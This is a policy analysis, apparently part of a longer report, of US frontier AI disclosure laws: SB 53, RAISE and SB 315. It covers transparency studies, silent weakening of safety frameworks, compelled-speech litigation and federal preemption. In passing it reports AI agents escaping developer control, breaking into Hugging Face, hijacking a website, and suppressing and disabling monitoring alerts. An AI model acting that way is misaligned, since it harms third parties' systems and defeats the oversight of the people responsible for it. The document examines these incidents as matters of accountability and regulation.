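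Delay is mainly a problem for licensing. Each week of review postpones useful work, including work by defenders who want to use a new model to find flaws in their software before attackers do. A firm deadline would help, but Congress would have to decide whether a model is approved automatically or stays off the market when the regulator misses the deadline. If the agency is understaffed, automatic approval will let dangerous models through, and keeping models off the market will hold up safe ones. A power to halt models avoids this choice, though officials may use it too late.

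Opponents also worry about competition with China. Biometric Update reports that the White House warned heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken America's position. An American order can't stop a Chinese developer from working, and halting an American model protects fewer people if a Chinese company has already published one with the same dangerous ability.

The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead American labs are and how long the interruption lasts. The Center for American Progress says the top American labs have a clear lead, and a company that is several months ahead can stay ahead through a halt of a few weeks. Repeated reviews of every model would use up more of that lead, so the objection is stronger against the MONITOR Act than against a rarely used emergency power.

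## Does disclosure make development safer? The argument and the evidence

Even the strongest of these proposals depends on developers disclosing what they know. The argument that disclosure makes development safer has four premises:

- developers know things about the safety of their models that others don't;
- the documents the law requires will reveal those things accurately;
- someone will act on what the documents reveal;
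- the gain in safety is worth the cost.

The argument that disclosure makes development safer requires the documents to contain the important warning signs, outsiders to notice them, and someone to act on them. Partial failures compound, so if each step succeeds for half of the warning signs that reach it, only one in eight leads to action.

### Do developers know more than outsiders?

The most direct evidence comes from the lawsuit that California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly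 disclosed 27 incidents. On those figures, OpenAI hadn't told the public about roughly two-thirds of them.

Both numbers come from one side in a lawsuit, and "lost control" could mean anything from an agent opening a blocked web page to one attacking another company. But the larger number came from OpenAI, and no outsider could have worked it out. After the break-in, KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it, and noted that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer.

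Developers don't always know either. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Bonta alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. A company can disclose only what it has noticed, so in this case a duty to monitor the agents would have done more good than a duty to report on them. OpenAI seems to accept this. In August it asked California for changes that, according to The Next Web, would require developers to monitor models in training for potential serious incidents.

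So the premise is sound for evaluation results, safeguards and known accidents, but weaker for problems a company has failed to look for, which may include the worst ones.

### Are the published documents accurate and complete?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building their main models, the models themselves and how people use them. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Most of the companies that legislators worry about were in a middle group (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) that averaged 36.

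The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the researchers rewrote many of the questions between editions and scored several companies for the first time. Comparing only the companies they scored in both years removes the second problem. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost between 2 and 6. Harder questions could explain part of those losses, but some companies clearly did stop disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

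The index's earlier results were more encouraging. In 2024, the researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and on average each company published new information on about 17 of the 100 questions. The average score rose from 37 to 58. Public pressure can evidently get companies to disclose more, but nothing obliges them to continue.

The index is also loosely connected to catastrophic risk. It gives credit for openness about energy use and data workers' pay, so a company could score 95 and still sell a dangerous model. The most relevant finding for safety is that companies usually publish their evaluation results but give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which makes it hard to know what a good test result means. Rishi Bommasani, who helped write both the California Report and the EU code,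 co-leads the index, so the people measuring transparency overlap with the people recommending it. The index's scores predate SB 53, and no later edition seems to have appeared.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies, the documents that SB 53 makes compulsory. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 grades so that readers can see where they disagree. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

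Any young industry would do badly against the standards of nuclear power, so the low scores aren't very surprising. The study's more informative finding is that a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, by doing only things that at least one AI company had already promised to do.

All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without attaching a measurable condition. If a company reports no "severe" risk, an outsider can hardly prove it wrong, so a law against misleading statements would be hard to enforce against such claims.

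The graders checked only whether a company had made a written commitment, not whether the commitment was good or whether the company kept it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standardised external audits exist.

### Changes that companies don't announce

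SB 53 requires a company to justify material changes to its framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested how well companies' explanations of such changes match what they changed. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the frameworks of 12 developers, seven of which had published at least two versions, then traced 710 commitments from one version to the next and compared the material changes with any explanation the company had published.

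Suppose a company deletes a promise to have two outside teams test each model and announces, "We have updated our approach to external testing." Readers learn that something changed but not that the promise is gone. This change counts as undisclosed under Zhu's strict standard but not under the lenient one. Companies failed to disclose 64% of material changes by the strict standard and 30% by the lenient one. So out of every 100 material changes, they disclosed about 36 clearly, hinted at 34 and didn't mention the other 30.

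Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not disclose 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

These numbers should be treated with some caution. A Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of the rows, and no second person coded them independently. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened, which raises the three-quarters figure. A weaker commitment can also be sensible, for instance when a company drops a test that every model now passes. But a company making sensible changes would have no obvious reason to be quieter about the weakenings, and the same pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions where Zhu could check for it.

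Zhu proposes requiring a list of changes as well as a justification. That seems right, and it would take very little work, because software can mark up the differences between two documents automatically. Anthropic has published such a comparison for every revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of those revisions in full and found that five of its 61 commitments had changed materially, and that all five changes were visible in the marked-up text.

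Anthropic has been less open with its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document whose wording on updates closely tracks SB 53. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three from its hosting site, so readers can't check the changes it reports. SB 53 requires a developer to publish the new version, but apparently not to keep the old one available.

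Nobody seems to have compared frameworks from before and after 1 January 2026, the natural way to test how SB 53 affected them. Zhu has released the collection of documents, so another researcher could do this, using developers below the computing threshold as a comparison group. But with 12 developers, perhaps half of them covered by the law, only a large effect would be distinguishable from chance. The EU code also came into operation only months earlier, so its effects would be hard to separate from those of SB 53.

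### A disclosure law for hiring software

Researchers who study AI audits have looked for lessons in another kind of disclosure law. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, cites two studies of New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the city has required employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for race and sex bias every year and to publish the results.

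For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants. Many of the other employers may not have broken the law, because it gives employers a lot of discretion over whether their software is covered. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or is ignoring the law.

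SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because it covers only a few well-known companies, and officials could quickly contact all of them. But the confidential summaries of internal risk have a similar weakness. If a company submits nothing, officials may not know whether it looked for dangers and found none or didn't look.

### What SB 53 revealed in its first year

Of the argument's premises, SB 53's first year best tests the one that someone will act on disclosures. Most of what the public learned in 2026 about safety problems at OpenAI, the company with the most eventful year, came from sources other than SB 53.

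| 2026 | What became public | How |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI may have released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required | A watchdog compared the framework with OpenAI's report on the model |
| July | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face noticed, and both companies published accounts |
| September | OpenAI had published no risk tiers for its latest models | The same watchdog compared the new framework with the model reports |
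| September | OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it |
| November | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI told state investigators |

The watchdog is the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies. It could make its allegations only because OpenAI had published a framework and reports to compare, so disclosure worked as intended. But both allegations concern missing safeguards or paperwork. The events in which a model did something dangerous came to light through a victim, a news agency and a state investigation.

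The February allegation shows how much depends on the wording of a framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project argues that this classification triggered a requirement for safeguards against misaligned behaviour under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that the company conceded its wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the report released with the model. That same report declared the model compliant. OpenAI may have been describing what it had always intended, but outsiders had no earlier text that would settle the matter.

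In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each new model is supposed to get a tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards. The document uses the EU's term "systemic risk", so OpenAI probably wrote it to satisfy both EU and California requirements.

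In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had already broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra mention no tiers. They instead assess the models under the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law.

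Whether this breaks the law depends on whether OpenAI assigned the tiers, which the public can't see. If it never did, it seems to have broken its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. If it assigned them but didn't publish them, the question is whether the reports summarise its risk assessments as the law requires. Not assigning them would be worse, because nobody would have formally judged how likely the models were to escape control, weeks after agents from the same company had done so. Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework, and no court has settled the question since.

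The dispute shows that a company can keep one document for the law and another for its real decisions, a weakness the drafters may not have expected. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as "focused on specific regulatory obligations", and told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also has a compliance document alongside its main policy. This is understandable, since lawyers and engineers need different things from a text. But if the duty to comply covers only the legal document, the company can loosen its working policy with much less risk, and readers of the legal document may learn little about how the company makes decisions.

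The Midas Project, a watchdog group, describes a wider pattern in which safety commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with releasing a model. But watchdogs tend to collect failures, and nobody has published a count of the commitments that companies kept when doing so was inconvenient.

### Who acted on it

No enforcement action under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. At the end of September, the state said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. It could therefore be investigating the missing risk tiers in private. If the state proved three violations, it could collect at most $3 million.

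The Hugging Face break-in made a gap in the law public, so legislators could see it without the filed documents. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", which fits the "trust but verify" design.

Ziosi and the other contributors to the Carnegie report of November 2026 also expect the law to change, calling it a critical first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build up its capacity for outside evaluation, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. The recommendations amount to a list of what the filed documents didn't provide in the first year. The contributors know the field very well, though several have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic,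 OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

There is little evidence on whether anyone else acts on the documents. Customers, insurers or investors might prefer companies with stronger frameworks, but no study seems to have looked for this under SB 53. The companies themselves might also behave better because they know they'll have to publish. That effect could be the largest, but it would be very hard to observe.

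### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta's suit was the most forceful action any government had taken over the break-in by December, and it relies mainly on older law. The first page of the complaint cites two statutes: the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. SB 53 isn't one of them, and the complaint's introduction doesn't mention it either.

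SB 53 could still support the complaint. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its internal policies. If those policies are part of its published framework, the alleged failure would also breach SB 53.

The older laws have practical advantages for the state. It doesn't have to show a catastrophic risk or a reportable incident, and a judge can order a company to change how it tests models, whereas SB 53 offers only fines. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026, Associated Press) reports that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made from the alleged practices.

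The fines could vary widely depending on how a court counts violations. According to Xinhua, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, or $5 billion if it instead counted a million misled users.

Disclosure helps the state's case in two ways. First, the state can show that a company misled the public only if the company told the public something, and much of the complaint contrasts OpenAI's assurances about safe testing with what happened. Second, Bonta uses OpenAI's more candid publications against it, citing an October report in which the company revealed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

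That second use could discourage openness, because an executive at another company might conclude that OpenAI got into trouble partly by publishing so much. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that every major lab had identified the same challenge and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI. The company also points to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published since the break-in. If Pusateri is right about the other labs, that is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, because a rule that binds every lab removes the advantage of keeping quiet.

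According to Bonta, the state found it hard to get information even with a subpoena. He alleges that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. If they're accurate, they suggest that a routine duty to report every loss of control would have served California better than a fight over documents months later.

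### What disclosure costs

There seems to be no public estimate of what it costs a frontier developer to comply with SB 53, even though companies and legislators argued about the law for months. Brookings estimates that the law's heavier duties cover about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

For a rough sense of scale, suppose each of eight companies needed 40 full-time staff to write the framework, prepare the reports and handle incidents, at $500,000 per person per year including overheads. Each company would spend $20 million a year, for a total of $160 million. For the hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $20 million is 0.1% of sales, or 2% of the cost of a single $1 billion training run. This estimate probably overstates the extra cost of the law, because the companies would employ many of the same people anyway.

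The usual reply to complaints about the burden of disclosure is that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily. In SB 53's findings, quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), the legislature recognised this voluntary publication as an industry best practice.

The reply is a good one, but it also weakens the case for the law. If companies would have published the same documents anyway, the law adds little to their costs but also changes little. Supporters need to show that it stops companies from backsliding, makes false statements punishable or brings the laggards up to the standard of the rest. Zhu's findings on weakened commitments are decent evidence of backsliding. The law may change the most at the laggards. Zhu found no explanation for xAI's four revisions of its framework, and SB 53 requires a company to justify such changes if they are material. Compliance takes more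 new work for a company like that than for Anthropic, and the public gains more from it.

### Innovation, small firms and China

Opponents of SB 1047, including OpenAI, argued that it would chill the AI economy. OpenAI didn't support SB 53 either until Newsom had signed it. Since then, according to The Next Web, it has backed the New York and Illinois laws, which have some stronger requirements, and become the first major lab to ask California for a tougher law. This suggests that OpenAI doesn't find these duties crippling, but it doesn't prove that they are harmless to everyone. A rich incumbent can absorb costs that would hurt a poorer rival, and OpenAI also had its reputation to repair after the break-in.

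SB 53's revenue test already spares small firms most of the work, but investors may worry that a startup would cross the threshold if it succeeded, or that legislators would lower the threshold before then. That could make a few investments less attractive, although writing a safety framework would presumably be a minor concern for a startup approaching $500 million in revenue.

The explainer *Landmark laws for AI transparency* identifies a different complaint as the industry's main one, that companies will have to follow inconsistent or duplicate rules in different states. OpenAI and Meta gave SB 53 soft support while warning about this, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that state AI laws could unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. As a complaint about cost, it is still fairly weak, because the three state laws share most of their definitions and a company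 that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The main additional requirement is Illinois's yearly audit. The complaint would become stronger if more states passed their own versions. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, of which only Michigan's would require outside evaluations.

The Trump administration's objection that state regulation slows American companies in a race with China is weak against disclosure. Writing reports takes staff time rather than chips, and a company can write most of a transparency report while it is still testing the model.

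Chinese developers may escape these duties in practice, so the law creates some inequality, though it may be small. In Wan and colleagues' index, DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the same middle group as the large American labs, so the American labs weren't noticeably more open overall before SB 53. The information that SB 53 adds is mostly about catastrophic risk, which is little help to a rival.

Disclosure wouldn't need to achieve much to justify its cost. At $160 million a year, it would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by about 1 in 6,000. Nobody can tell whether it does, because researchers can't count disasters that didn't happen. They would have to look for smaller signs, such as a company delaying a release to avoid publishing a bad result. No such case has come to light under SB 53, though a company would have little reason to announce one.

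## Legal objections: compelled speech and state against federal rules

A disclosure law whose benefits outweigh its burdens can still fail if a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. As of early December 2026, neither had happened to SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. But a related California law was before a federal appeals court, and Congress had considered two ways to override the state laws.

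### When government can make a company speak

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. Courts review a law more leniently when it only requires a seller to state undisputed facts about its product. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three tests that courts use.

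| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that dictate what a speaker says, by default | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest (few laws survive) |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and isn't unduly burdensome (most laws survive) |

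The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 case about an Ohio lawyer whose advertisement promised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs.

The Court made this test harder to use in 2018, when it struck down a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres to disclose information about their services. It said abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies can now argue that even a requirement to disclose facts should not get lenient review if people disagree strongly about the subject.

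The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, went further in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they moderated content in categories chosen by the state, such as hate speech and misinformation. The lower court had upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement. It suggested that the state could still require companies to publish their existing moderation policies. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed parts.

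*NetChoice v. Bonta*, from the same year, is closer to frontier AI. It concerned a California law that required online services to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. The Ninth Circuit again applied strict scrutiny, because companies had to "opine on" the risks. A safety framework is also a company's account of how its product might hurt people. The court treated the reports as compelled speech even though they were confidential, so a state can't avoid this objection just by having companies send their documents to officials.

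### A release date, a test result and a judgment

Suppose a law makes a developer publish its model's release date, the result of a biology test and its own judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Requiring disclosure of the release date would pass the *Zauderer* test, and probably *Central Hudson* too, because the date is a plain fact about a product on sale.

The test result is harder to classify. Suppose it shows that beginners using the model completed 31% more steps of a practice task than beginners with only web search. This is a fact, but a developer could argue that it isn't commercial speech, because few people choose a chatbot by how much it would help someone make a weapon. The state could reply that business customers and insurers care about such results.

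The developer could also argue that the result is controversial. Courts have struck down required cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in fried food, and the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. But those warnings made companies repeat the state's conclusion, whereas this developer would be reporting its own measurement. Experts can dispute what 31% means without disputing that the developer recorded it. A law that requires only the number and the method would probably be upheld, while one that made the developer add "this model may help build biological weapons" would be much more likely to be struck down.

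A developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable is an opinion, and a court could easily apply strict scrutiny to a law that required the developer to publish that opinion. The state would have a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. It would be harder for the state to show that no narrower rule would work, because it could ask for the test results instead and let readers judge the risk.

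The July FRONTIER Act and SB 53 require developers to disclose the date of risk assessments and, at least for large developers, the results. Both also require large developers to explain how they decide whether to release a model, though neither directly requires them to publish a judgment that the risk is acceptable. Given what the Ninth Circuit suggested in *X Corp.*, requiring that explanation is fairly safe from a compelled-speech challenge if the company is describing a policy it already has, but less safe if it has to invent one to cover the state's list of topics. SB 53 requires some of both. It would more likely than not survive a challenge, since its topics concern the developer's own product rather than political controversies.

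The July FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to publish a redacted copy of their verifier's report, even if it concluded that their safeguards were inadequate. This requirement looks more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold think judges may be more suspicious of disclosures that undercut a company's message than of those that explain how a product works. The government could avoid this problem by publishing the redacted version itself, since it receives the report anyway.

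### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The main test of these questions is xAI's suit against AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. In its motion to block the law, xAI argued that AB 2013 is unconstitutionally vague and that, as applied to xAI, it compels speech and takes property without compensation. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) considered the case worth following because the complaint previews wider constitutional arguments, even though the law itself is modest.

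Judge Jesus Bernal denied the motion on 4 March 2026. His order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length, treats the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He leaned toward finding them factual and uncontroversial, but still applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but it needed to show a likelihood to block the law early. He also rejected the vagueness claim for now, noting that xAI had no trouble using "dataset", a word it called unclear, in its own complaint.

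xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records that the institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief on 22 July. Perhaps surprisingly for such a group, it sided with the state on the speech claim. According to the Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, the brief argues for giving governments substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. No ruling on the appeal seems to have appeared by early December, and AB 2013 remains in force.

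The choice of test matters for SB 53 because, under *Central Hudson*, California would have to show that publishing frameworks and reports directly advances public safety, and the evidence from the law's first year is thin. Bernal made a similar point about AB 2013, saying that further litigation might show that its summaries are of limited use to consumers.

No developer seems to have challenged SB 53 on these grounds. xAI, the most likely challenger, has little reason to sue because, as Bullock points out, it complies by publishing a minimal framework that describes its practices in general terms. A law with stricter requirements for what a framework must contain would give companies more reason to sue.

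Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments and to tie each disclosure to the product. That would also make the documents easier for outsiders to check.

### Floors, ceilings and the president's order

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call both preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, as with the minimum wage, or a ceiling, which they may not. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, a state could shorten that to 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

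Opponents of state AI laws first tried to block them without offering much to replace them. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which its backers later offered to cut to five years. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

In November 2025, President Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes, as quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). His executive order in December directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome.

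A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law already violates the Constitution or a federal statute. The order didn't stop New York or Illinois from enacting their laws. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, concludes that preemption will require a bipartisan deal in Congress.

### The Great American AI Act

The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 attempted such a deal. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including training a model, evaluating it and deciding whether it meets the threshold for release. States would have kept their general laws and their rules on how people use AI after release.

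SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 deal largely with those earlier stages, and the Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect these three measures most. According to a document from Trahan's office quoted by Roll Call, the draft would have "federalized" all three, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. If Congress had passed the draft at the end of 2026, Illinois's audit duty, due to start in January 2028, couldn't have taken effect before about 2030. But the draft included federal audits, so developers wouldn't necessarily have gone unchecked.

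It is less clear what other state laws the clause would have preempted. Some commentators thought it covered only the three frontier laws, but Bullock doubts that courts would have read it so narrowly. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule on selling meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. By the same logic, a state chatbot law that a company could obey only by retraining its model might count as regulating development. Bullock thinks the clause would almost certainly have preempted AB 2013 and parts of Texas's AI law too, and the draft offered no replacement for some of what they cover.

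Obernolte and Trahan released the draft with four other House members, two from each party. According to DLA Piper, their reasons include greater uniformity. The Washington Examiner reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

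Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good. He would have accepted preemption limited to the state duties that Congress replaced with federal ones.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The July FRONTIER Act moved towards that kind of trade but removed the three-year limit. The later proposals instead left stronger state laws in place.

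| | Great American AI Act, June draft | July FRONTIER Act | FRONTIER revision, SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| State rules displaced | Those specifically regulating model development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reporting | None that are stronger than the federal rules |
| Duration | Three years | No end date | |
| Effect on SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Largely suspended | Most disclosure, audit and reporting duties displaced | Remain wherever they are stronger |

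The July rule, set out in Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text, would have let states keep laws that don't target AI developers, so California could still have sued OpenAI for public nuisance. States would also have kept laws on child safety, on how businesses and individuals use AI, and on their own governments' purchases.

Safety duties aren't among the subjects on which section 9 would have displaced state law. Read literally, the section would have stopped a state from requiring a transparency report but not from banning the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as New York's legislators first voted to do. SB 53's whistleblower protections would apparently have survived too. The sponsors probably didn't mean to let states ban a model's release while stopping them from requiring a report, and a developer would argue that a state ban interfered with the federal scheme.

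The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" but doesn't define "new". California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they already exist. A court would probably reject that argument, since the sponsors' stated purpose was a uniform national standard (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

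The ban on state incident reporting also refers to any "AI model", not just frontier models. A state might therefore be unable to make the developer of a small distilled model report the theft of the model's weights, even though the federal bill wouldn't require that report.

The timing could also have left a gap. If the July bill had become law on 1 January 2027, section 9 would apparently have applied at once, but large developers would have had until January 2028 to publish a federal framework, so for a year no law would have required them to publish one. Federal incident reporting could have taken until the end of June to start. AVERI, the AI auditing institute, supported the bill in a statement on Capitol Releases but asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready, which a single sentence in the bill could have ensured.

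Trahan's November revision drops the limit on stronger state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three serious proposals pending in December would override such laws. The midterm elections probably made that change easier, because Democrats will control both houses from January and Trahan no longer needs to offer preemption to win Republican votes in the House. That may also explain why Obernolte hasn't joined the revision.

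### Do the state laws conflict?

The best argument for uniform rules is that the strictest state's rule on training or testing applies in practice to the whole country, including people whose own legislators rejected it. A developer trains one frontier model to sell everywhere and can't afford to train another for New York. If two states impose incompatible requirements, the developer has to break one law or leave one market. Even compatible duties add paperwork, and staff may spend days filling in forms when they should be containing an accident. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the July bill, called the alternative to a national standard a "fifty-state patchwork".

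Incident reporting is a good test, because the deadlines in California and New York look very different. If a developer discovers a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, New York's 72-hour deadline falls at 9 a.m. on Thursday and California's 15-day deadline falls on 16 March. Both states define an incident the same way, so the developer's lawyers need to decide only once whether an event qualifies. A report sent to both states on Wednesday meets both deadlines.

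The two duties therefore overlap but don't conflict. If all fifty states copied them and each form took two hours, the company would spend 100 staff hours on every incident. That's trivial for a company with $20 billion in revenue, although the work could fall in the same week as a break-in. A shared form would remove most of it. Two state laws would conflict if one required a company to publish a security flaw within three days and the other prohibited publication until the company had fixed it. The three frontier laws don't seem to contain anything similar.

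The laws are also similar in most other respects. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in July, before any governor had signed one of the leading state bills, that the bills shared a core of transparency rules despite some notable differences.

The comparison supports the complaint about the strictest state, because from January 2027 New York's three-day deadline will in effect replace California's fifteen-day deadline for any company covered by both laws. But the complaint is fairly weak as a constitutional argument. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

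Bullock makes a better argument for federal rules, which is that states lack the staff and expertise to run a complicated technical programme. SB 315, for instance, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but gives no Illinois agency explicit power to write rules for the audits. The US Commerce Department has decades of experience writing such rules. This argument supports a federal law, but Congress could pass one without forbidding state laws that go further.

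### What state experiments have contributed

Supporters of state laws argue that nobody yet knows which rules work, so it is better for several legislatures to try different ones than for Congress to choose one set for everybody. A mistake in a state law is also easier to correct than one in federal law.

The federal bills are the best evidence for this. Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. That draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, and the July version changed this to the 72 hours used in New York and Illinois. The July version also added a yearly compliance audit like the one in SB 315, which Illinois's governor had signed 17 days before the bill was introduced. Both require an auditor with "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". If the Senate had kept the moratorium in 2025,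 Congress might have had none of these laws to copy.

The three laws don't work as controlled experiments, though, because they cover the same few companies. If Illinois makes a developer hire an auditor, that developer has been audited wherever it operates, so nobody can compare companies with and without the duty. States can still show whether a rule is workable and what it reveals, as California did when the Hugging Face break-in turned out not to be reportable.

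A ceiling would also prevent states from responding to later dangers. Bullock's main worry about the June draft was that it would block laws states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when models will be more capable. Congress has found AI laws much harder to pass than states have, so a federal framework written in 2026 could stay in place long after it had become inadequate. This objection is even stronger against the July FRONTIER Act, whose ban on state rules had no end date.

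On the merits, a federal floor, which states could exceed, is the better starting point. Congress could override individual state duties later, once the federal versions were working, and could require a shared reporting form in the meantime.

A federal floor is politically difficult because Obernolte and other Republicans got preemption in return for accepting federal oversight, and a bill without it would still need the signature of a president who has demanded a single national standard. Supporters of the floor may have to choose between a federal law with some preemption and no federal law at all. States would give up little in a narrow, one-to-one trade that began only when the federal duties did, and much less than under the three-year clause in the June draft.
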